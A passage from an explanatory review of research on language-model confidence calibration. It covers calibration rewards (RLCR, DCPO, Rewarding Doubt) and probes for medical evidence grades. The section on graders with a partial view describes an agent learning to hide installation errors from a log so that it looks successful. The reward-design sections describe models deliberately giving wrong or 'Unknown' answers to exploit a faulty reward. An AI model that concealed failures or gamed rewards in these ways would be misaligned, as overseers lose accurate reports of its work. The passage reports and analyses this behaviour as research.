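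The threshold's effect was clearest in the confidence values, which clustered just above it. On tasks where the model's usual accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection and 19.2% when the program picked at random. This fits the theory, because a wrong answer that gets the bonus is penalised least when its confidence is just above the threshold.

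The largest effect size, 5.35, is the least informative. It compares how far confidence exceeded accuracy on tasks below and above the threshold. Lovén and colleagues warn that counting every answer separately makes this figure larger than an analysis by task would. Random selection also produced an even larger effect, 6.47, so most of the difference probably comes from the model's existing overconfidence on hard tasks.

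All five of the experiment's hypotheses also held for Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. The bonus worsened their Brier scores, with effect sizes of 0.76 and 1.06. But the clustering depended on the selection rule. Under a rule that never preferred the less confident of two answers above the threshold, the clustering reversed at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 because the program chose answers near the top of the range.

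The selection program was designed to reward confidence above a threshold and, as expected, it picked answers above that threshold. The experiment shows that real answers vary enough in confidence for the predicted pattern to appear. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training produces the same pattern.

### Graders who see only part of the work

The supervisor in the trilemma can compare reports with outcomes afterwards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies graders who never see everything that happened. Its model has no confidence report, and optimisation instead inflates the grader's impression of how well the work went.

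In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. The grader sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages, but the log looks the same with or without it if the installation succeeds. The agent gains 1 point for installing the driver and 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt and a further h points for hiding a failure.

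If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or hidden a failed attempt, for a total of −4 − h. A grader who suspects a hidden failure with probability s values that log at

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − h) = 1 − s(5 + h)

An openly reported failure is worth −4, so hiding it looks better when the grader's suspicion, s, is below 5 / (5 + h), where h is the extra penalty for hiding. If h is 5, the cut-off is 50%. A grader with a suspicion of 20% values the short log at −1, although a hidden failure is really worth −9. Training on this grader's judgements therefore favours hiding errors, even though the grader dislikes the practice.

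A suspicious grader can cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent produces a long log that the grader does not want. Lang and colleagues simulated this with a 50% chance that the installation would succeed. When the grader put the probability that silence meant success at only 10%, the trained agent produced the unwanted log. When that probability was 90%, the agent skipped the installation and let the grader assume it had worked.

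They call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation and the production of costly, unwanted proof overjustification. A simple identity explains why at least one of them must occur when training on the grader's judgements leads to the wrong behaviour:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained behaviour has a higher apparent value than the truly best behaviour but a lower true value. Its value must therefore be overestimated more, or underestimated less, than that of the best behaviour.

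The result depends on several assumptions about the grader:

- The grader estimates the value of each attempt and is more likely to prefer one the further its estimate exceeds the other's.
- The grader has a fixed belief about the events it can't see, and doesn't know exactly how the agent behaves.
- The same events always produce the same observations.

Training must also have unlimited comparisons and find the best behaviour for them. A grader who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would make no error on average that the agent could exploit. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't calculate expected values in this way, but they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. Telling the training program what the grader believed led to the best behaviour in three of the four cases they simulated. Outside a simulation, developers would have to find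 out what graders believe.

### Which conditions hold for chat models

The results have different requirements:

| Requirement | Equal lift for all claims | Lift to a threshold | Misleading a grader with a partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accurate confidence | Brier score | A proper score | None |
| Approval | Rises in a straight line | Starts at a fixed threshold | Depends on the grader's estimate of the work |
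| Calibration | Confidence compared with p for each claim | Confidence compared with p for each claim | Not used |
| Training | Reaches a nearby optimum | Tries reports as high as the threshold | Fully optimises the grader's feedback |

Ordinary preference training has no reward term for accurate confidence, so w_C is zero. If approval keeps rising with confidence, the model maximises its reward by reporting a confidence of 1, whatever the evidence. This resembles the Llama-3 model that Leng and colleagues trained with a biased reward model, which rated its confidence 10 out of 10 almost every time. The trilemma's formulas apply more directly when developers reward both calibration and sounding sure.

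The shape of the approval rule is mostly unknown. The experiments on reward models compared only two or three levels of confidence, too few to tell whether approval changes with confidence in a straight line or jumps at a threshold. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, plain openings scored higher than both hedged and emphatic ones. Such a reward would push a model towards plain statements. It also violates the assumption, used in the analysis of training, that more confidence never lowers approval.

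The required form of calibration is also stricter than the usual one. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and 50% on the rest. If it reports 70% every time, it is calibrated in the usual sense and meets a threshold of 0.7 on every task. This avoids the trilemma, but the supervisor can't tell which tasks are riskier. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model avoids the conflict.

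The agent in the decision problem knows p exactly, but chat models don't. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) even finds that four families of open models state higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. This reversal isn't universal, since stated confidence distinguished correct answers from errors better than chance in other experiments described earlier. Lovén and colleagues reply that their model describes the rewards in training and doesn't require a network to calculate p and decide to exaggerate. But training can only respond to differences the network detects. If the network can't distinguish claims with true chances of 0.2 and 0.6, it can't learn to exaggerate its confidence in only one of them.

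Chat models show little sign of working out the best response to a payoff rule while they answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, under the same kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, yet the models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence also barely changed, as honesty requires, because a penalty doesn't alter the chance of being right.

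The stated confidence was still useful. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When Wang and colleagues used its stated confidence to decide optimally whether to answer, the average rose to −0.09. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as penalties rose, though not enough, so how models respond to stated rules seems to vary with the model or the prompt.

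Confident language can affect a model's actions without any such calculation. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted expressions of confidence or doubt into models' reasoning before they chose whether to answer alone or use a tool. Doubt made them use the tool more often than confidence did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and task. Whether an insertion changed the decision was only weakly related to whether the model could solve the problem unaided.

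The conditions for misleading a grader are easier to meet. People who rate a chatbot often can't see the web pages it read or the commands it ran, and the model doesn't need to estimate its own chance of success accurately. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made people with limited time approve more wrong answers, resembles this situation. The assumption that graders' beliefs stay fixed is less secure, because graders who discover a hidden failure may become more suspicious. In the CUDA example, hiding errors no longer benefits the model once their suspicion passes the cut-off.

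## What happens when training rewards accurate confidence

Post-training could inflate confidence because nothing in the reward discourages it. If so, a reward that penalises misplaced confidence should reduce the inflation. Leng and colleagues' corrected methods and Huang and colleagues' cap on the DPO margin both adjusted training on preferences. Newer methods compare the confidence a model states with an answer key, or with how consistently the model gives the same answer. If these methods work, they show that the reward can change stated confidence. They wouldn't prove that the old reward inflated it, because a new reward could also correct a problem that had another cause.

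### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which most of the later papers use as a point of comparison. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, then states a confidence c between 0 and 1.
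3. A program checks the answer and sets z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The response earns a reward of z − (c − z)².
5. GRPO updates the model with these rewards, without the division by the standard deviation that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

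p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The slope of this expression with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the best confidence is c = p. Putting p in place of c gives

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The incentive to improve accuracy is weaker on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, either increase adds 0.10.

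Without the first z, only the Brier penalty remains, and the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly is −p(1 − p). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.24, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, the same reward as an answer that is certain to be right with a confidence of 1. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained to answer correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero and its expected calibration error (ECE) was a perfect 0.00, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence in them.

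### What RLCR changed

The main experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each training question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two-thirds of the questions. They compared RLCR with GRPO training that rewarded only correctness, then repeated the comparison with mathematics problems and with other models. The new tasks in the last two columns are question sets from outside the training domain.

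| Model and training questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward → RLCR | ECE, ordinary reward → RLCR | Accuracy on new tasks | ECE on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 50.8% → 49.3% | 0.48 → 0.20 |
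| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 65.5% → 65.6% | 0.29 → 0.17 |

The two training methods also used different prompts, since only RLCR's included an instruction to analyze uncertainty. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training, Damani and colleagues added the instruction to the ordinary model's prompt and removed it from the RLCR model's. The ordinary model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model's rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the training.

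Most of the overconfidence on HotpotQA existed before training with the ordinary reward. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B already had an ECE of 0.53 there, with an accuracy of 39.7%. Training for correctness raised its accuracy and left its stated confidence close to the maximum, which is why its ECE of 0.37 equals the share of answers it got wrong. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, ordinary training did add some overconfidence, raising ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. The experiment therefore mostly shows that overconfidence survives reinforcement learning because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't reward the model for lowering its stated confidence.

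An ECE of about 0.2 on new tasks is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers when it attempted the same question repeatedly. On HotpotQA, its confidence in the different answers added up to about 1, as it should, but on less familiar questions the total was often above 1. Averages over datasets can hide such problems. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, all the methods were right about 90% of the time, so the ordinary model looked well calibrated even though it gave 85% to 100% confidence on everything.

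### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Giving the Brier penalty more weight to improve calibration further can backfire. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show why in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They consider any pair of rewards, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and ask when a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

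If the rewards make honesty the best policy, a model with a chance p of being right expects

p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

A slight change in p changes this amount at a rate of f(p) − g(p). The reported confidence changes too, but near the optimum this has no first-order effect. The scheme rewards greater accuracy at every level if this gap is never negative. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap is smallest at zero confidence, so it's enough to check that f(0) is at least g(0). In RLCR both are 0, so the condition is just met. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers f(0) to −1 while g(0) stays at 0, so the condition fails. It also fails for a log penalty with full weight, where f(0) is negative infinity.

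The table gives the expected reward for an honest report:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty only | RLCR | RLCR with doubled penalty | Correctness with log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the doubled penalty, a model gains by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 50%. With the log penalty, the cut-off is about 65%. Tan and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B, using a version of HotpotQA that also had paragraphs missing. These were the accuracies after training:

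| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses were largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts, and the models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but the doubled penalty did little harm on BigMath, an easier set. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also kept an accuracy of 59.5% when Damani and colleagues trained it with the log penalty on similar HotpotQA questions. Models trained with a faulty reward therefore don't always learn to give up, even though the reward favors it.

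Some users would prefer an "Unknown" to a likely mistake. Kalai and colleagues' exam rule rewards that answer when the chance of success is below a stated threshold t. Their models would be following a rule given in the question, but a model that stops attempting hard questions during training also loses the chance to get better at them.

Tan and colleagues found a close connection between the two ideas. Imagine that the model takes Kalai and colleagues' exam at every threshold t from 0 to 1, and that stating a confidence c means answering at all thresholds below c and abstaining at the rest. If the exam at threshold t has the weight 2(1 − t), the total reward for a right answer is

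∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and the total for a wrong answer is

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t / (1 − t) dt = −c²

These are the RLCR rewards. Other weights give other safe schemes. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe scheme has this form, except that it may add a fixed bonus for being right.

### Which way the errors lean

Two reward schemes can favor the same stated confidence but penalize deviations from it differently. Suppose a model's answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct. Under RLCR, stating either 0.8 or 0.4 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested a "safe" scheme that, for a stated confidence c, gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Under that scheme, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038, so a model that can't estimate the probability precisely does better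 to err on the low side.

They ordered eight safe reward schemes from most to least tolerant of overconfidence and used them to train models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Models trained with more tolerant schemes were mostly more overconfident. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, even though they also had to state their confidence throughout training. Because confidence changed gradually with the reward, this is better causal evidence than a comparison of two rewards. The one exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to produce answers in the required format.

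A reward can be hard to learn from even if it never favours wrong answers. The scheme that penalised overconfidence most heavily left Qwen2.5-3B with an accuracy of 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for the correctness reward and 51.1% for RLCR, a gap that the theory doesn't predict.

### Training the confidence separately

A simpler way to stop a model from sacrificing accuracy is to train only its confidence, not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then held the answer fixed and trained only the confidence it gave next, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward was the log score, with penalties capped to keep them finite. Training Llama-3-8B this way on TriviaQA cut its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Leng and colleagues' two methods,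 which depend on a reward model's preferences, left ECE at 0.33 and 0.36 in the same test.

Since the answers hardly changed, the original overconfidence was avoidable. The model's existing knowledge could have supported much more accurate confidence in the same answers. Some of the improvement may come from patterns specific to trivia, such as which topics the model tends to get wrong. Tests on other subjects help to judge how much. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but AUROC reached only 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, while ECE stayed at about 0.29. The model had learned something general about its own mistakes, but much less than the trivia results suggest.

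The method also worked less well on some other models. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a single reward for both goals sets them against each other. Their method, DCPO, trains both parts of the response at once but gives them separate rewards. The words of the reasoning and the answer earn 1 or 0 for correctness. The words of the confidence statement earn

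−|c − target|

where the target mixes the response's own correctness with the share of right answers in its GRPO group.

When training makes more of an overconfident model's attempts right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy normally shrinks. Suppose the model is more confident in right attempts than in wrong ones, by d on average. Moving a small share δ of attempts from wrong to right raises accuracy by δ and average confidence by dδ. Since d can't be more than 1, the gap doesn't widen. Ma and colleagues prove that training for accuracy and training for accurate confidence oppose each other in such a model, because the first raises its average confidence and the second has to lower it. But their proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, while training is raising it.

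A more practical concern is that a single reward can penalize correct reasoning for a poorly chosen confidence score. Under RLCR, a correct derivation followed by a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.36, when high confidence would have earned nearly 1, and training applies the lower reward to the derivation too. Rewarding the derivation and the confidence separately avoids this. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

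The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each method and report that RLCR reduced accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary GRPO and 41.6% for DCPO. The gap between RLCR and GRPO amounts to about two of the contest's 30 problems. Over all five sets, RLCR scored 56.5%. GRPO scored 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from its probabilities but 57.4% when it had to state a number, so most of RLCR's apparent drop in accuracy may come from asking the model to state its confidence. RLCR's average ECE (0.139) was close to DCPO's.

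DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw, because absolute distance isn't a proper score. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and can't tell the good attempts from the bad. If the target weights individual and group results equally, it is 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. The model then minimizes its average distance from the target by reporting the median target, 0.8, instead of the honest 0.6. The flaw matters less if the model can often tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, which DCPO's good results may indicate.

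### A narrow starting range

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) a large set of mathematics problems and sampled ten responses to each. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was just as concentrated at high values among the wrong answers.

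This slows learning in a way that a short formula describes. If a model states the value i with probability πᵢ, the average push towards that value is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it and ū is the model's average reward. Consider problems that the model solves half the time, and suppose it says 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. The honest 0.5 expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 and the 0.95 expects 0.4525, so the push towards 0.5 is 0.01 × 0.2005, or about 0.002. If the model used both numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.051, some 25 times as strong.

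When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model kept giving only a few different confidence scores for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC did not improve during training, although in their final results RLCR raised average AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82. Starting with so few confidence scores seems to limit what the model learns without preventing it from learning.

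To fix this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence to the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The training set has the same number of examples for each target. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

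Wang and colleagues applied this step before five reinforcement-learning methods. For three of them, the ECE columns give the results without and with the extra step, and the accuracies are without it:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
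| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 44.0% | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 → 0.143 | 43.7% | 0.240 → 0.189 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 → 0.104 | 44.0% | 0.324 → 0.173 |

RLCR scored slightly higher on accuracy than both DCPO and the plain correctness reward, so these figures don't support the idea that it must give up accuracy. They also confirm the weak transfer in the earlier studies. All the models trained on mathematics, and even with the extra step their ECE on other tasks was between 0.17 and 0.19. The extra step isn't enough by itself, because without reinforcement learning afterwards it lowered AUROC on other tasks from 0.66 to 0.61.

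### Rewarding faithful expression

Training can also reward a model for stating confidence that matches its own consistency. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence number to every sentence. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence from how well the sentence agreed with other sampled responses. A response's faithfulness score is the share of its sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to that estimate. The reward depended mainly on this score, but also on correctness, how well confidence matched correctness, and format.

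The metacognitive feedback comes from asking the model to guess F for its own response. Its accuracy at this is

Z = 1 − (guess − F)²

When a response has above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its GRPO advantage by 1 + Z. For example, if the response's faithfulness score F is 0.8 and the model guesses 0.5, the multiplier is 1.91. Among these responses, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model guessed more accurately.

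Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. Their faithfulness measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The Brier scores compare the models' internal confidence with correctness.

| Model and measure | Original | Same rewards without the multiplier | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
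| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | 31% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Brier score | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, Brier score | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Faithfulness transferred to new tasks far better than calibration did in the other experiments, with scores of at least 0.81 on all ten datasets. It's less clear that self-assessment caused the improvement. The multiplier is at least 1.75 whenever the guess is within 0.5 of the true score, so it also gives faithfulness more weight in general, which could explain part of the gain.

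In the Llama results, metacognitive feedback made the model's numbers more faithful than training without the multiplier did, but its internal confidence became a worse guide to correctness. Rewarding faithfulness also does not discourage the confident errors that Huang and colleagues saw recur when they repeated a question.

This is the only one of these methods designed to produce hedged prose. The trained model learns only to produce the confidence numbers. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives each sentence with its number and a list of suitable hedges, then rewrites the text, so the better wording depends on this separate step. Faithfulness after the rewriting was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, almost the same as before.

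### Correct answers and supported ones

None of these rewards measures evidential support. Training on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed comes closest, because the model loses evidence it needs. But if the model remembers the answer from earlier training or guesses it correctly, RLCR gives the highest reward for a confidence of 1, even if the supplied text doesn't support the answer. The model learns to be cautious about missing evidence only to the extent that missing evidence leads to wrong answers in the training set.

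Training with an answer key also works only for questions that someone has already settled. In early 2008, there was no answer key for tight glucose control, and a developer who used the official guidelines instead would have rewarded full confidence in the treatment. Rewarding a model for stating its internal confidence faithfully requires no answer key, but a model that had read many confident guidelines could have repeated their advice consistently and been rewarded for the same full confidence. To teach the caution that Treggiari and colleagues showed, the developer would have had to include a rating of the trials themselves in the reward.

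## Whether models signal that a claim is weakly supported

Researchers need claims with already rated evidence to test whether a model sounds more certain than the evidence allows. Medicine has many such claims, because expert panels routinely grade the evidence for treatments, tests and preventive services.

### How medicine grades evidence

The best-known scale for rating evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers apply it to one outcome at a time, such as deaths within a year. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were poorly run, contradict one another, included too few people or tested something different from the question, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it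 if the effect is very large, so observational evidence that smoking causes lung cancer can receive a high rating.

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, advises its authors to match their wording to the grade:

| Grade | Meaning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "reduces deaths" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could differ substantially | "probably reduces deaths" |
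| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | "may reduce deaths" |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

By this convention, the plain wording that Wu and colleagues' chatbot used by default would imply high-grade evidence every time.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on screening and prevention, grades services by letter. An A means high certainty of a substantial benefit. A B means at least moderate certainty of a worthwhile benefit, and a C means at least moderate certainty of a small one. A D means at least moderate certainty that a service has no benefit or does more harm than good, and an I means that the evidence is insufficient. The grades therefore combine certainty with benefit, so a D can rest on excellent trials.

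Neither scale gives the probability that a claim is true, since strong evidence can also show that a treatment doesn't work. *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026), by the founder of the health-information service Metafact, describes a random sample of Cochrane reviews covering 1,567 interventions. About 10% had high-certainty evidence on their main outcome, 30% moderate, 34% low and 24% very low. In the IAI TV interview *John Ioannidis*, the Stanford professor of medicine gives a lower figure for 1,567 interventions, 5.6%, because he counts only those with high-quality evidence of a benefit.

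### Grades in the network and grades in the answer

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used such grades to test 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Six were adapted for medicine and four were trained to reason at length. The study collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources and put 20,611 of them on a four-level scale:

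| Source of the graded claims | Claims | How the study assigned grades |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | A program estimated each trial's risk of bias. The best quarter became moderate, the middle half low and the worst quarter very low |
| Established practices that later trials overturned | 395 | High, as the apparent grade before the reversal |
| US Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | High for strong evidence, moderate for sufficient, low for insufficient |
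| USPSTF | 122 | A became high, B moderate, C low, and D or I very low |

Each model read the claims one at a time, and Tayebi Arasteh recorded its activations at the last token. A probe then learned to predict the grade from these activations, using 14,425 of the claims, and was tested on 3,093 others. For each claim, the probe gives a probability p to each of the four grades. Numbering the grades from 1 to 4 turns these into a single score:

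score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄

In a separate test, the models had to rate the strength of the evidence for each claim as "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". They did this once without examples and once after seeing two examples of each grade.

The probes found some signal in every model. Tayebi Arasteh calculated how well they separated each grade from the other three and averaged the results, which gave a median AUROC of 71.8 on a 100-point scale where guessing scores 50. When the training labels were shuffled, the median fell to 44.8. The grades that models stated carried almost no information:

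| Median across models | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims given the assigned grade | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the assigned grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Picking one of the four grades at random would be right 25% of the time. Without examples, six models gave no usable grades because they either ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade. Tayebi Arasteh left them out of that comparison.

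Tayebi Arasteh concludes that clinical models carry a signal of evidence strength that they don't express. This conclusion depends on what the assigned grades measure and what the probes detected, and both support it less strongly than the headline result suggests.

### What the assigned grades measure

The gap in accuracy between the probes and the models is misleading, because 48.5% of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) had the grade "low". Answering "low" every time would have beaten most of the 22 probes, and only two clearly did better than that. The probes had learned how common each grade was from thousands of claims. The models saw only eight examples, spread evenly over the grades, which suggested the wrong proportions. The rank correlations are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on knowing how common each grade is, and the probes still did better on them.

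More seriously, 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer. Each reports one trial's finding, and its grade depends on how that trial's estimated risk of bias ranked against the others. A doctor who read only a one-sentence finding could hardly tell whether the trial's methods put it in the best quarter or the worst. The ranking also made half of the trials "low" whatever their quality. Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", so a model that answered "moderate" for a well-run trial in the middle band could have been rating it sensibly.

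Of the 513 claims graded "high", 395 describe practices that later trials overturned. A model with access to the later trial could reasonably rate the evidence for the old practice as low, but the study would count that answer as wrong. Some of these practices, such as compression stockings after a stroke, never had strong evidence.

The scale also treats evidence against a claim inconsistently. When strong evidence shows that a service doesn't work, the claim that it does work is rated "very low" if the source is the USPSTF but "high" if it is the Community Preventive Services Task Force. This affects too few claims to change the totals (19 from the USPSTF and at most two from the other panel), but the four levels therefore don't measure a single thing. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that putting the sources on a common scale required judgement.

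The models' failure to state these grades therefore doesn't show that they would confuse a treatment backed by dozens of trials with one backed by none. The USPSTF claims come closest to testing this, because an expert panel rated the whole body of evidence for each claim. But there are only 122 of them, so a 15% test set contains about 18.

### Words that give the grade away

Tayebi Arasteh's own controls count against the idea that models internally represent the strength of the evidence without expressing it. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters in the claims reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe's for any model. Adding a model's activations to these counts made the predictions worse by 5.6 points on average. Once the classifier's score was controlled for, the probe's correlation with the grade fell to 0.11 and wasn't statistically significant in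 any model.

The probes also failed when the source changed. They scored 52.0 when trained on two of the grading systems and tested on the third, no better than with shuffled labels (53.1). Results on new medical topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use, which is worse than guessing, to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The perfect scores occurred where all the claims on a topic came from one source, so the probes could succeed by recognising that source's style. When the study held the source constant, the median score was 59.9, so some of the signal doesn't depend on differences between sources. That signal isn't only length, rare words or hedges, because a classifier using just those features scored about 11 points lower than the probes.

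The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest score (75.7), while Qwen3-14B scored 70.4. If the probes were detecting an understanding of clinical evidence, we would expect larger models to do better, so this is further evidence that they were not. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to the surface features of the text, which a simple probe can detect more easily.

The study also tested whether the signal was really about truth, using a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated. The direction in the network for grade predicted truth no better than chance. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the grades also differed in style. Nearly all the low-grade claims in that set were statements about single trials in one standard style, while the high-grade claims were overturned practices and community health findings. The probe told the grades apart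 almost perfectly (99.9), but it could have done so by style alone, and we wouldn't expect a detector of writing style to predict truth.

In six models, changing the activations along the grade direction also affected the models' stated certainty no more than changing them in random directions did.

Probes could still be used to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check. Those trained for this reached a median AUROC of 69.2. But their median accuracy was 70.6%, and flagging every claim would have scored slightly higher because 73% of the test claims counted as weak. A classifier that reads only the text also does about as well as a probe. The earlier experiments on factual questions gave better evidence that models have knowledge they don't use, since probes could predict which answers a model would get right.

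### Ordinary answers about health

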